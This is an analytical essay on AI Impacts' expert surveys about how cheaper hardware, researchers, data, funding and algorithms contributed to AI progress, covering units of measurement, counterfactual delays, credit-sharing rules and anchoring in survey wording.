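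In the extreme case, a respondent measures progress by a single event. The designers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov, expected each tenfold increase in speed to add about 200 Elo points. By that estimate, running at a quarter of the speed would have made it about 120 points weaker. A machine evenly matched with Kasparov at full speed would then have scored about a third of the points against him. Someone who measured progress by whether a computer could win that match might have said that, with the slower hardware, all of the progress would have been lost.

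The same loss would make no difference to that measure today. In 2021, the best chess program was rated 665 points above the highest rating any human had ever achieved. Losing 146 points from a fourfold reduction in computing would still have left it more than 500 points ahead.

### How the unit decides the answer

The problem is especially clear with the time horizon, which METR measures in human working time. In METR's Time Horizon 1.1 estimates (2026), GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, a much later model, has a horizon of 320 minutes. This is about a 91-fold increase, or 6.5 doublings.

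If AI had made only half of those doublings, the horizon would have reached about 33 minutes. Someone who measures progress in doublings would say that 50% of it was missing. Someone who measures it in minutes would say about 90%, because the horizon would have grown by 30 minutes instead of 316. Both answers are defensible and rest on the same facts.

(The example shows the effect of the unit. It does not describe the survey's scenario, since the time between the two models was much shorter than a decade and hardware was only one cause of the growth.)

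We can estimate the effect of hardware on its own from the model families that Whitfill and colleagues compared. Within those families, the horizon grew roughly as the 0.45 power of training computation. With that exponent, the change from 20 to 5 means a 63% loss of progress measured in minutes. Measured in doublings, the loss is 46%, because a power law is a straight line when both quantities are on log scales. An economist who calls the relation a power law and an engineer who calls it logarithmic may therefore be describing the same relation in different units.

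Measuring progress in Elo ratings involves a similar choice. Fogelson and colleagues point out that Elo is the logarithm of another measure of playing strength, in which a player's chance of winning is their own strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. A steady gain in Elo therefore means exponential growth in strength. With the chess estimate of 242 Elo points for every tenfold increase in computing, the lost progress is 46% if measured in Elo and 68% if measured in strength.

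Equal doublings of a time horizon are not necessarily equal steps in difficulty, even though measuring in doublings turns the trend into a straight line. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. They used the data to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI depends on the time it takes humans, rather than assuming, as is usual, that each doubling of that time adds the same amount of difficulty. They found that difficulty barely increased between 2 and 30 minutes and rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

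In the 33-minute case, the doublings that AI missed would then be mostly the hard ones, so lost progress measured by difficulty would be well above 50%. The new curve predicted results left out of the fitting better than the usual method did, which is a good reason to take it seriously. But it describes one collection of software tasks, and for 29% of them the human time is an expert's estimate because successful timed attempts were too few or unavailable.

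The choice of unit also affects how much measurement errors matter. METR revised its horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 down by 35% and 57%. Those horizons are so short that the revisions hardly change progress measured in minutes, but they add 0.6 and 1.2 doublings, respectively, to the progress made since then, which is a lot when the total is about 6.5.

The best unit depends on the purpose. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use AI to write code. One has to check the work every few hours and wants as few mistakes as possible between checks, so a model that is almost always right has little room to improve for her. The other wants to hand over the longest task that the model can complete with a tolerable risk of failure, and the length of that task has no upper limit. If both answered the hardware question, they could give very different percentages without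 disagreeing about computers. Some of the spread in the survey's answers may come from similar differences in purpose.

### The same loss as a delay

The loss can also be measured as a delay. If computation per dollar grew 20-fold over ten years at a steady rate, it had grown 5-fold after 5.4 years. In the imagined world, 5-fold growth takes the full ten years. Under the logarithmic assumption, with hardware as the only driver, the field in that world would take ten years to make the progress it actually made in 5.4. It would be 4.6 years behind, which is 46% of the decade.

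A delay has the advantage of not depending on the unit of progress, because the systems that existed after 5.4 years were the same whether one rates them in minutes, doublings or Elo points. If hardware is the only driver, even the linear rule gives the same date, although it puts the lost progress at 79%.

If other inputs also contribute, the delay is shorter. Suppose that progress was steady, that hardware supplied half of it and all other inputs combined supplied the rest, and that these contributions add. The field would then be 2.3 years behind, at the level it actually reached after 7.7 years.

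How far behind the field is at a given time differs from how late it reaches a given level. At the slower rate, computation per dollar takes 18.6 years to grow 20-fold. A field that depended only on hardware would be 4.6 years behind at the end of the decade, but it would take another 8.6 years to reach the level the real field had attained by then. The delay keeps growing for as long as the slower rate continues.

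Whitfill and colleagues forecast the second kind of delay if growth in computing slows, and find it is longer for more demanding milestones. For tasks that take a person a month, they forecast that AI systems will reach 50% reliability four years later than the past trend suggests, and 80% reliability seven years later. The delay also depends on how quickly the benefit of extra computing diminishes. When they let it diminish faster than a power law implies, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven. The levelling-off in their data gives some support to this faster decline.

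Converting the survey medians into delays requires knowing what respondents meant by progress. If they thought of progress as arriving in equal amounts each year, losing 60% of a decade's progress would put the field six years behind. If they thought of it as growing in proportion to computation per dollar, most of the progress came in the last few years of the decade, and the same loss would mean a delay of only 2.8 years.

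## What the imagined world changes and what it holds fixed

AI Impacts described only the change in the cost of computing and left respondents to work out the rest of the imagined world. Besides judging how cheaper computing affects progress, respondents had to decide whether laboratories would have had the same budgets, bought the same kinds of chips and used the same algorithms. They also had to decide whether to believe the factor of 20.

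### Did costs fall by a factor of 20?

In 2016, AI Impacts told respondents that computing costs had fallen 20-fold in ten years. Its *Recent trend in the cost of computing* (2017) found that recent improvement was slower. It uses the launch prices and theoretical speeds of GPUs to estimate that computation was becoming ten times cheaper only every 10 to 16 years. Records from Passmark, which publishes benchmark results for computer parts, gave about 12 years. At those rates, costs fall by a factor of 4 to 10 over a decade, or about 7 on the Passmark figures. The real decade may have been closer to the imagined world than to the 20-fold fall respondents were told about.

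AI Impacts compared its result with two longer records, a 75-year trend that would produce an 18-fold fall in prices per decade and a 25-year trend that would produce a fall of more than 300-fold. Grace explained why such records are a poor guide to a single decade. They cover ten or fifteen successive tenfold improvements, so individual prices can be badly wrong without hiding the trend. Over a few years, similar errors could completely hide a threefold improvement, and the two worlds in the survey question differ only fourfold. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing*, for example, describes a failed half-hour attempt to verify a 2015 price that was less than a tenth of those the researchers had found themselves.

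Epoch AI later produced an estimate much closer to the premise, using 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021. It found that computation per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, which implies a 17-fold fall in the cost of computation over a decade. The fall was about 28-fold for the GPUs that machine learning researchers commonly used and about 10-fold for those that offered the most computation per dollar each month. Epoch AI considered doubling times below two years or above three implausible, which implies a fall of between 10-fold and 32-fold. A 20-fold fall was therefore a reasonable round figure for that period.

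The premise may be too low for chips designed for AI. Part of their improvement comes from calculating with shorter, less precise numbers. Our World in Data measures only 32-bit calculations, so it leaves this part out. When Epoch AI adjusted for the length of the numbers, it found that Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, offers about 37 times as much computation per dollar as the company's P100 did in 2016.

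All these figures cover the purchase price of chips and leave out electricity, cooling and buildings. Leaving out energy, at least, makes little difference. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) estimated that energy accounts for 2–6% of the cost of developing a leading model, compared with 15–22% for server parts other than the chips and 9–13% for the equipment that connects the servers.

If the premise is wrong, a respondent who simply applies a formula to 20 and 5 gives the same answer as before, but that answer doesn't apply to the actual decade. A respondent who knows the real figure must choose between keeping the 5-fold fall and keeping computing four times as expensive as it really was at the end of the decade. The table shows the lost progress under each reading, assuming that hardware is the only driver and that every doubling adds the same amount.

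| Actual fall in cost over ten years | Basis | Costs fall 5-fold instead | Computing ends up four times as expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7-fold | AI Impacts, Passmark records to 2017 | 17% | 71% |
| 17-fold | Epoch AI, GPUs from 2006 to 2021 | 43% | 49% |
| 20-fold | The survey's premise | 46% | 46% |
| 54-fold | Epoch AI, 2023–2025 rate continued for a decade | 60% | 35% |

With the slowest rate in the table, a well-informed respondent could defend either 17% or 71%. The fastest rate may also help explain the 2022 median of 60%, which is too high for a logarithmic relation if the premise is true. Respondents who had watched AI chips improve by much more than 20-fold may have seen a 5-fold fall as a deeper cut than AI Impacts intended. To reach 60%, they would still have had to credit hardware with all of the progress, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

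### A fourfold cut against a twofold one

AI Impacts halved the number of researchers and the funding, but made computing four times as expensive. A larger restriction should reduce progress more even if the inputs are equally important, so the medians do not directly show which input mattered most.

One way to compare the inputs on equal terms is to treat the hardware cut as two successive halvings of computation per dollar, each removing the same fraction of the remaining progress. The 2022 median for hardware was a 60% reduction in progress, which leaves 40%. The square root of 0.40 is 0.63, so each halving removes about 37%. That is close to the 35% for funding and below the 50% for both training data and algorithms. Researcher effort is still lowest, at 25%.

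The same calculation for 2016 converts hardware's 50% to 29% per halving. This moves hardware from a tie for first place to last place, just below researcher effort at 30%.

Each halving may not remove the same fraction of the remaining progress. If each removes the same amount instead, the 2022 figure is 30% per halving. If progress is linear in computation per dollar, the first halving removes 40%, more than the second. All of these figures are below the 50% for data and algorithms. Grace and colleagues reported that a smaller fall in computing costs would have had the greatest effect. This correctly describes the answers to these five questions, but it doesn't show that respondents thought progress was most sensitive to hardware.

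The original comparison is defensible, however. The hardware question roughly halves the number of doublings in price-performance, and the algorithms question works in much the same way. In both cases, the field starts the decade where it really started and then improves more slowly.

Half of one trend can be far larger than half of another. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates for language models, which put the time for the computation needed for a given performance to halve at six to eight months. At the slowest of these rates, ten years contain 15 halvings. Without half of them, the same result would take about 180 times as much computation, compared with four times as much under the hardware cut. If progress depended only on effective compute, slower algorithmic progress would therefore cause a much greater loss than expensive hardware. Respondents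 in 2022 instead estimated that the loss from slower algorithmic progress would be ten points lower than the loss from expensive hardware.

These rates come from recent language models and may not apply to the whole decade. Respondents probably weren't thinking in those terms, since AI Impacts had suggested they picture insights arriving half as often. Still, hardware looks less important than algorithms when compared per halving, and far more important when compared per unit of effective compute. The survey gives no reason to prefer either scale.

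### When the shortage arrives

The cuts also differ in timing. Half of the researchers are missing from the first day in the researcher question, whereas both worlds start with the same prices in the hardware question and the gap grows from there. If costs fall steadily, computing in the imagined world costs 1.4 times what it really did after two and a half years, twice as much after five, and four times as much only at the end of the decade. On a log scale, the average gap over the decade is twofold.

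This matters most for progress that builds up through research. Suppose each year's experiments add to a stock of knowledge, every year counts equally, and the amount a year adds depends on the logarithm of the computation available. The widening gap then reduces the decade's progress as much as a constant twofold gap would. On that view, the hardware cut is about the same size as the halving of researchers, and the 60% doesn't need to be split into two steps. Respondents would then be attributing much more importance to hardware than to researcher effort.

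For progress that depends on the largest model a laboratory can train at the end of the decade, the relevant price is the final one, where the gap is fourfold. The conversion to 37% is then more appropriate, but the cut in researchers raises a separate difficulty, because the field at that point has half as many researchers and also inherits the results of ten years of research by half as many people.

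Many measures of progress fall somewhere in between. If a laboratory spends the same amount on computing every year, it buys about 2.5 times less computing over the decade in the imagined world. The shortfall is larger if spending grows, because the laboratory then buys most of its computing in the later years, when the gap is wide. Fattorini and colleagues estimated that the cost of training the most computation-intensive models has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If a laboratory's whole computing budget grew at that rate, it would buy about 3.5 times less over the decade.

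The difference in timing matters even more after the decade ends. If the researcher cut and the slower hardware path both continued for another ten years, the field would still have half as many researchers as in the real world, but computing would be 16 times as expensive. A forecaster applying the survey answers to a longer period therefore cannot extend the two cuts in the same way.

### Funding pays for the other inputs

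Laboratories spend much of their money on researchers and computing, so the funding question partly overlaps with the questions about those two inputs. According to Fattorini and colleagues, chips and staff were the two largest costs of developing models such as GPT-4 and Gemini, at tens of millions of dollars each.

If an average laboratory cut everything in proportion, half the funding would mean half the researchers and half the computing. The 2022 medians suggest that halving researchers would leave 75% of progress and halving computing about 63%. Multiplying these figures gives 47%, a loss of 53%, but the median answer for halving funding was a loss of only 35%. The mismatch was smaller in 2016, when the predicted loss was about 50% and the median answer was 40%.

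Some mismatch is likely because different people answered each question and the multiplication is crude. But the funding figure may also be lower because a laboratory that loses half its budget can cancel its least promising projects first. The researcher question rules out the equivalent choice, whereas AI Impacts did not restrict what a laboratory with less funding could cut. Salaries might also have been lower if every laboratory had less to spend, so half the money would have paid for more than half of the researchers.

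The overlap makes the hardware question ambiguous too. AI Impacts fixed the number of researchers and the amount of funding, but for hardware it fixed only the price of computing, leaving respondents to decide how much laboratories would buy at that price. A laboratory with a fixed budget can still buy more computing by employing fewer people. If the budget can grow, the respondent is imagining both more expensive chips and more funding, which mixes a cut in one input with an increase in another.

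### How laboratories might have responded

The *price elasticity* of demand is the percentage by which the quantity bought falls when the price rises by 1%. The calculations so far hold spending fixed, which assumes an elasticity of 1. If prices are four times as high, laboratories then buy a quarter as much computing. With an elasticity of 0.5, they buy half as much and spend twice as much. With an elasticity of 1.5, they buy an eighth as much and spend half as much.

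Training costs grew 2.4-fold a year, or fourfold about every 19 months, which suggests that laboratories could have spent more. Increasing their spending would have been easier early in the decade, when training runs were cheap. However, this growth is not enough to infer the elasticity, because the value of AI systems was rising while computing was getting cheaper.

Some buyers have faced a price difference close to the one in the survey. Nvidia designed its H20 chip for China, where American export controls ruled out its better products. The H20 delivers about a third as much computation per dollar as the H100, according to Epoch AI's figures. Buyers nevertheless increased their spending on it from $1.75 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to $4.43 billion a year later, before sales collapsed as new restrictions took effect. Expensive computing clearly did not deter these companies, although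 nobody knows how much they would have spent on better chips. The comparison also uses peak speeds, and the H20 may be better value for some kinds of work.

Laboratories could also have put more effort into specialized chips. Google's TPU v6e provides about two and a half times as much computation per dollar as the GB300, and Amazon's Trainium2 provides nearly twice as much. If more companies had developed such chips sooner, they might have closed a good part of a fourfold gap. But Epoch AI values these two chips at roughly what Google and Amazon pay their manufacturers, while the price of the GB300 includes Nvidia's high profit margin. Some of the apparent advantage therefore comes from avoiding that margin rather than from a better design.

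More efficient algorithms are a third possibility. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the price of achieving a given score on demanding benchmarks has fallen 5-fold to 10-fold a year because of economic forces, better hardware and better algorithms. The algorithms alone contributed about a threefold improvement a year. At that rate, they would take about 15 months to offset a fourfold rise in hardware prices. If computing had been more expensive, researchers would have had a stronger reason to look for such savings, but they could have run fewer experiments to find them.

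All these responses reduce the loss, but expensive computing could also have increased it. Companies invested in AI because earlier systems had impressed them, and some of those systems depended on cheap chips. If those early successes had come later, the investment might have too. A respondent who accounts for this delay should expect an elasticity above 1 and give a higher answer than someone who holds spending fixed.

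Whether the imagined world should include people's adjustments to the change depends on what the estimate is for. Holding everything else fixed isolates the effect of computing, and respondents don't have to guess how a whole industry would have behaved. It also suits a policy such as a legal cap on computing, because a laboratory cannot escape a cap by spending more money, though it can still look for better algorithms. A forecaster who expects chips to improve more slowly needs the effect after everyone has adjusted. AI Impacts did not say which effect it wanted, so the published medians probably mix the two.

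### Fogel's canals

Economic historians faced a similar choice in the 1960s. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), Robert Fogel estimated how much the United States would have lost in 1890 if it had never had railways. His measure, the *social saving*, was the extra cost of moving the same goods between the same places without trains.

The answer depended heavily on what would have replaced the trains. *Social savings* (Leunig, 2010) reports that if horse-drawn wagons had been the only alternative, the loss would have exceeded a third of national income. When Fogel also allowed for the country's rivers and canals, his first estimate of the loss on farm produce travelling between regions was about 1%. The economic historian Lance Davis, in an essay on the book, gives its figure as 0.6%.

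For shorter journeys within regions, Fogel first considered only existing waterways. He estimated a loss of 2.8% of gross national product (GNP) by comparing transport costs, or 2.1% by comparing farmland values. He then allowed for adaptation. Using detailed terrain maps, he identified 37 canals, totalling 5,000 miles, that would have been worth building without railways, and he assumed that more roads would have been improved. These adaptations cut both estimates by more than half, to 1.2% and 1.0%.

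Fogel put the loss for all freight at no more than 4.7% of GNP. As Davis summarises the result, without railways Americans would have reached by 31 March 1890 the income per person that they actually reached on 1 January.

One important difference is that the survey's hardware question makes computing more expensive but does not abolish it. Respondents still have to do what Fogel did and work out what people would have used instead. Fogel was working with known technologies and could estimate the cost of each canal from its route. Respondents have to consider algorithms that researchers would have discovered if chips had been more expensive, and nobody can estimate in the same way how much work those discoveries would have taken.

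Fogel's method also overstates the loss from having no railways, because it assumes that people would have shipped just as much at the higher price. In reality they would have shipped less and avoided some of the cost. Leunig notes that allowing for this with an elasticity of 1 reduces Fogel's agricultural estimate by 28%. Fogel accepted the bias because he wanted to show that railways were not indispensable, and even an exaggerated loss would support that if it was small. Holding laboratories' behaviour fixed would give a similar upper limit only if all of their responses reduced the harm from expensive computing, and a fall in investment would increase it.

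The main objection to Fogel is that he counted only the direct savings on transport. The economist Paul David argued that cheap transport also allowed other industries to grow and produce at lower cost, and that the full benefit might be ten times the social saving. David gave no examples, but Leunig suggests the mail-order company Sears, whose 1897 catalogue ran to 786 pages. Sears depended on fast, reliable deliveries that canals could not have provided.

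If computing had been four times as expensive, whole lines of AI work might never have started. General-purpose models are candidates, because they cost a great deal to train and pay for themselves by serving millions of users. A respondent who estimates the loss by counting how many of their actual projects laboratories could still have afforded will miss part of it if the surviving projects would have achieved less without the others.

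## Why the answers for several inputs add up to more than 100%

The five medians add up to 210% in 2016 and 220% in 2022. Each answer describes a separate imagined world in which only one input was lower. No single world can lose more than 100% of the progress, but losses from separate worlds don't have to add up to any particular total.

AI Impacts did not tell respondents that their answers about inputs should add to 100%, although it gave that instruction elsewhere in the same surveys when it asked for the probabilities of five possible outcomes of advanced AI. A few people may have divided up 100% anyway. In 2023, Grace and colleagues removed answers from seven people whose probabilities for a series of dates summed to 100%, although they were not supposed to. Each person answered about only three inputs, so someone who divided 100% among them would give an average answer of 33%. Of the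 ten published medians, only the two for researcher effort are lower than that. If everyone had divided 100% among three inputs, the averages for the five inputs would total about 167%, so this behavior alone could push the total above 100%.

### Counting the same progress twice

Suppose output equals hardware multiplied by algorithms, which is how effective compute works. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses effective compute as its core input. If hardware and algorithms both rise from 1 to 4, output rises from 1 to 16, a gain of 15. If hardware had not improved, output would have reached only 4, a gain of 3. Lost progress is therefore 12 of the 15, or 80%. The same calculation gives 80% for algorithms, so the two losses add up to 160%.

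The extra 60% is progress that needed both improvements. Better hardware alone would have added 3 units to output, and so would better algorithms alone. The other 9 units of the gain appear only when both improve. Removing either improvement therefore loses all 9, and adding the two losses counts them twice. Inputs that make each other more productive are *complements*.

The total can be much higher with more inputs. If output were the product of five inputs that each rose 4-fold, removing any one improvement would remove about 75% of the gain, and the five losses would add up to about 375%.

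The surveys asked about reducing each input, not removing it, which makes their totals more surprising. If each input contributes separately to progress, in proportion to its amount, halving it removes half of its contribution, so five such answers should total 50%. The deeper hardware cut could raise the total, but only to 79%, even if hardware had contributed all the progress. Even if every cut eliminated its input's entire contribution, the total would be no more than 100%.

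Overlap between funding, researchers and the other inputs probably accounts for part of the excess. But the medians for computing, data and algorithms alone total 140% in 2016 and 160% in 2022.

Adding medians can also push the total above 100%, even when each person's answers add up to 100%. For example, three people might estimate how much of AI progress came from computing, data and algorithms. If one answers 50%, 50% and 0%, another 50%, 0% and 50%, and the third 0%, 50% and 50%, the median for each input is 50%, and the medians add up to 150%.

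This is unlikely to explain the survey totals. At least half of the respondents to each question gave the median or a higher number. If nobody answered below zero, the average must therefore be at least half the median, and the five averages must total at least 105% in 2016 and 110% in 2022. For the totals to be that low, almost half of the respondents would have had to answer 0% to every question. AI Impacts has released the anonymised data for 2022, so anyone could check how often one person's three answers add up to more than 100%.

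### Ways to divide the credit

Someone who wants shares that add up to 100% has to choose a rule for dividing the progress that needed several inputs at once.

One option is to assign credit by **order of arrival**, so that each input gets credit for what it added when it came. If hardware improves first in the example, it raises output from 1 to 4 and gets 20% of the credit. Algorithms then raise output from 4 to 16 and get 80%. If algorithms improve first, the shares reverse. This rule suits a laboratory that bought new chips one year, rewrote its software the next, and wants to know what each change added at the time. It is less useful for a decade in which everything improved together.

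The progress lost without an input equals the share it would get if it were added last, when everything it works with is already in place. The surveys in effect treat each of the five inputs as the last one added, which helps explain why the answers add up to more than 100%.

The **Shapley value** averages an input's contribution over all possible orders, so there is no need to choose one. Hardware adds 3 if it comes first and 12 if it comes last, an average of 7.5, which is half of the gain. *Who's responsible?* (2019) uses this rule to divide an AI model's performance between its learning algorithm and its training data. It notes that the Shapley value is the only division that meets four conditions of fairness, including that an input that never adds anything gets no credit. A company could use the Shapley value to split a bonus between its hardware and algorithms teams.

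An input's **logarithmic share** is the fraction of output's doublings that it accounts for. If output doubled four times and hardware accounts for two of those doublings, hardware's share is 50%. This is a natural way to describe past growth. When two inputs improve at steady rates over the same period, and each is credited with what it adds each day, each input's fraction of the total credit exactly equals its logarithmic share.

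All the rules except order of arrival give 50% here because hardware and algorithms improved equally. The last column of the table shows the results when they improved unequally.

| Rule | Both rise 4-fold (hardware / algorithms) | Hardware rises 2-fold, algorithms 8-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Lost progress | 80% / 80% | 53% / 93% |
| Order of arrival, hardware first | 20% / 80% | 7% / 93% |
| Order of arrival, algorithms first | 80% / 20% | 53% / 47% |
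| Shapley value | 50% / 50% | 30% / 70% |
| Logarithmic shares | 50% / 50% | 25% / 75% |

Researchers have applied the last two rules to AI. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) uses Shapley values because its model is nonlinear, so the coefficients cannot be converted directly into shares. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports logarithmic shares.

Of these shares, only the last-added input's share estimates how much progress would be lost without that input. In the first example, hardware has a Shapley share of 50%, but 80% of the gain would be lost without it.

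The survey medians are also not enough to calculate Shapley values. Five inputs, each either cut or left alone, make 32 combinations, and the calculation needs the amount of progress in every one. The surveys cover only six of them, the real decade and the five worlds with a single cut. An input's Shapley value is a weighted average of the effects of cutting it in different combinations, and the effect of cutting it alone has a weight of only one-fifth.

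### Substitutes

*Substitutes* are inputs that can replace each other. A hospital with mains electricity and a backup generator keeps its lights on if one fails, but not if both do. Losing either one alone reduces the lighting by 0%, so the two losses add up to 0% even though the hospital needs electricity.

Fogel's estimate of what nineteenth-century America would have lost without railways was so small because canals could have partly replaced them. An estimate for railways alone is little help in judging how much the country depended on cheap long-distance transport of some kind.

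Whether two inputs are complements or substitutes can depend on the unit of progress. In the example where hardware and algorithms both rise 4-fold, losing either improvement removes 80% of the gain in output, so the two losses add up to 160%. If progress is measured in doublings of output, each loss is two of the four doublings, and the losses add up to 100%.

Now suppose progress means the score on a test, and the odds of a correct answer equal hardware multiplied by algorithms. The odds rise from 1 to 16, which takes the score from 50% to 94%. Without one of the improvements, the odds reach 4 and the score reaches 80%. This loses 14 of the 44 points gained, or 32%, and the losses for the two inputs add up to 64%. The inputs now behave like substitutes because the test is nearly saturated, and either improvement alone produces most of the gain.

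So the same laboratory, with the same chips and algorithms, can have losses that total 160%, 100% or 64%, depending on the unit. AI Impacts let respondents choose their own unit, so it is hard to tell how much of the high totals comes from beliefs about how AI research works and how much from the choice of unit.

### What a joint cut would add

To find out whether a respondent sees two inputs as complements, a survey has to ask about cutting each one separately and then both together. Suppose someone expects a 40% loss from half as much algorithmic progress, and another 40% loss from half as much work on datasets. These two answers are compatible with very different views, which would become visible only when the person estimated the loss from both cuts at once:

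- 80% would mean that the inputs contribute separately.
- 64% would mean that each cut removes 40% of whatever progress is left after the other. By this measure the inputs are complements, since the joint loss is smaller than the sum of the separate ones.
- 40% would mean that the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions. Once the field is short of new algorithms, it has no use for the extra data.
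- 95% would mean that they are substitutes, and that each had been covering for the lack of the other.

This comparison works for both partial and complete cuts, because it compares the sum with the joint answer instead of with 100%. It works best if the same people answer all three questions, although some would just add up their two earlier answers. With random allocation, AI Impacts could compare average answers from separate groups, but an average might hide a split between people who see complements and people who see substitutes. People also choose different units, and a joint answer in one person's unit is hard to compare with single answers in another's.

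AI Impacts asked only about cuts to one input at a time, although each respondent answered three of the questions on inputs, enough for two single cuts and a joint one. For 2016 it also published correlations between the answers. These show whether people who gave a high number for one input also gave a high number for another, which may only mean that some people tend to give high numbers. They don't show what respondents would expect if both inputs were lower.

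Cutting two inputs cannot remove more than 100% of progress, so if one person's answers for two inputs add up to more than 100%, that person must see them as complements or count some of the same losses twice. In 2022, the medians for computing and algorithms added up to 110%, as did those for computing and data. In 2016, no pair of medians exceeded 100%. The 2022 medians only hint that individual respondents gave such answers, because the medians come from partly different people and the excess is small.

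### Does this rule out a dominant input?

Grace and colleagues argued in their preprint that the fairly even answers are evidence against cheap computing being the dominant driver of progress. Whether they are right depends on how the inputs combine and on what "dominant" means.

If the inputs contribute separately, the argument works well. Suppose cheaper hardware had supplied 80% of progress, with each doubling contributing the same amount. The correct answer to the hardware question would then be 37%, and the answers for halving each of the other four inputs should total about 10%. The median answers for those four added up to 160% in both 2016 and 2022.

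With complements, a field can depend almost equally on two inputs that grew by very different amounts. If hardware improves a thousandfold and algorithms tenfold, and output is again their product, then 99.9% of the gain disappears without the hardware improvement and 90% disappears without the improvement in algorithms. Someone looking only at these two losses might conclude that neither input dominates, although hardware has a logarithmic share of 75%. When most of the gain depends on both inputs, both losses are close to 100%, so they can't differ much.

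The argument is also weaker if one input drives the growth of another. A respondent who believed that growing computation caused most algorithmic progress could still say that half as much algorithmic progress would have reduced overall progress by 50%. That answer is about how much algorithms matter, whatever made them possible, so cheap computing could still have driven much of their improvement.

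The paper never claimed that the answers were shares, and the best defence of its conclusion does not require them to be. People who call cheap computing the dominant driver may mean that cheaper chips would have produced much the same progress even if the field had done worse at everything else. If so, halving algorithmic progress or the work on datasets should have reduced overall progress only slightly. But the median respondent expected to lose 50% from the algorithms cut in both years, and 40% or 50% from the data cut. Complementarity strengthens this objection, because inputs that depend on each other cannot produce much progress alone.

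If respondents understood the questions, this defence is convincing but limited. The answers are good evidence that researchers did not think cheap computing would have been enough by itself. They are much weaker evidence about whether researchers thought it had contributed more than all the other inputs combined, or had made the others possible.

Fairly even medians could also hide a large minority who think that computing dominates. Everyone who received the hardware question should also have received two of the others, so the released data could show how many people rated hardware far above both.

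## How wording, examples and number sense move the answers

A researcher who answers 50% to the hardware question may have a definite view of how computing drives progress, or may have typed the first plausible number that came to mind.

Respondents had little time for arithmetic. Grace and colleagues estimated that the 2023 survey took a median of 16 minutes. Besides any questions on inputs, a typical respondent gave 12 numbers about when AI would be able to do four tasks, at least three more about human-level AI, and five probabilities for its long-term effects. That probably left about a minute for the hardware question.

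In that minute, a respondent has to imagine a world with more expensive hardware, judge how large the change is, decide how much progress would have suffered, and express the result as a percentage lost. Suppose a computer vision researcher remembers waiting weeks for her university's few GPUs. The memory makes a shortage easy to picture, but it reflects her own laboratory more than the field. She guesses that computer vision would still have made about 70% of its progress. Because the question asks for the percentage lost, she should type 30, but in a hurry she may type 70.

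Another respondent might skip most of these steps and answer an easier question, such as how important hardware is on a scale from 0 to 100. If he thinks it is very important, he might type 70. He would probably have typed about the same number if AI Impacts had asked him to imagine costs falling by a factor of 10 instead of 5, even though the loss would be only half as large under the logarithmic assumption.

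### The numbers in the question

*Anchoring* occurs when a number mentioned in a question pulls people's answers toward it. Tversky and Kahneman described the best-known demonstration in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant, then asked what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median answer was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65.

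The numbers in the hardware question are more tempting than a number on a wheel because they are possible answers. AI Impacts offered 75 and 20 as examples, and its description of the smaller price fall as "around half as far" suggests 50. The two examples are 55 points apart, as were the wheel's 10 and 65. If the examples influenced answers as much as the wheel did, a group shown only 75 would give a median about 20 points higher than a group shown only 20.

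The real effect is probably smaller. Respondents saw both examples, whose effects may partly cancel out, and they know more about AI than most people know about the membership of the United Nations. But they might reasonably take an example as a hint from the survey's designers.

Even a little copying would shift the median noticeably. Suppose that, without any examples, answers would be spread evenly between 10% and 90%, with a median of 50%. The median would rise to 60% if one respondent in five instead copied the example of 75%, and fall to 40% if one in five copied the example of 20%.

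The answers to the other questions are some evidence against a strong anchoring effect. If respondents had relied heavily on the examples, the median for researcher effort, which had examples of 50 and 20, should have been higher than the medians for data, funding and algorithms, which had only the example of 20. Instead, it was the lowest of the five in both 2016 and 2022. The medians also range from 25% to 60%, even though everyone who answered three of these questions saw the number 20 three times. Anchoring may have raised the hardware median, but it can't explain the ranking as a whole.

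A more direct check would be to look for clusters of answers at 20, 50 and 75. AI Impacts published histograms of the 2016 answers, but only 64 were for hardware, so a handful of people choosing the same number could look like a cluster. The released data from the later surveys are better suited to this. Clusters at 20 and 50 would mean little, because people tend to choose round numbers when they guess, but a cluster at 75 would be more informative, particularly if 75 were much more common for hardware than for the other inputs.

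Even a cluster of answers at 75 might not come from copying, since 75 is the answer AI Impacts recommended to anyone who thinks progress is proportional to computation per dollar. Someone who thinks progress is proportional to every input should also answer 50 for researcher effort. If most people who answered 75 for hardware answered much less than 50 for researcher effort, copying would be more likely, though some of them may believe that only computing has such a strong effect.

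Nobody seems to have published a randomised test that shows these examples to some respondents and not to others. Comparing survey years can't replace such a test, because the wording hardly changed and any distortion from the examples probably recurred each time. AI Impacts omits the examples when it quotes the five questions on its page of 2022 results, but it says almost all of that survey's questions were identical to those of 2016, so respondents probably saw the examples.

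The closest thing to such a test is a 2023 survey in which Grace and colleagues asked a different question, how much society should prioritise AI safety research. All respondents saw four examples of this research, and a random half also saw a fifth, about finding and reducing bias in AI models. The two groups' answers differed by only 0.03 standard deviations. With 1,329 respondents, a difference of about 0.15 would probably have been detectable. This is mildly reassuring, but the extra example contained no number and respondents chose from five verbal options, so they had no example answer to copy.

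### What happens when researchers change the question

Experiments on other questions about AI have found much larger effects of wording. The most extreme comes from *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), in which Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues asked college graduates to estimate existential risks from AI. Grace and colleagues report that the answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. Six orders of magnitude is the difference between one chance in a hundred and one in a hundred million. Estimates were much lower when the researchers gave example odds of unlikely events.

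Estimates of lost progress cannot move that far. Almost everyone will answer with a whole number, so the smallest likely answer above zero is 1% and the largest is 100%. Low-probability risks are also a special case, because someone who thinks in whole percentages may not consider a chance of one in a million until an example brings it to mind. The survey's examples, 20 and 75, are both moderate and could still discourage very small or very large answers, although many people in 2023 answered 0% or 100% anyway.

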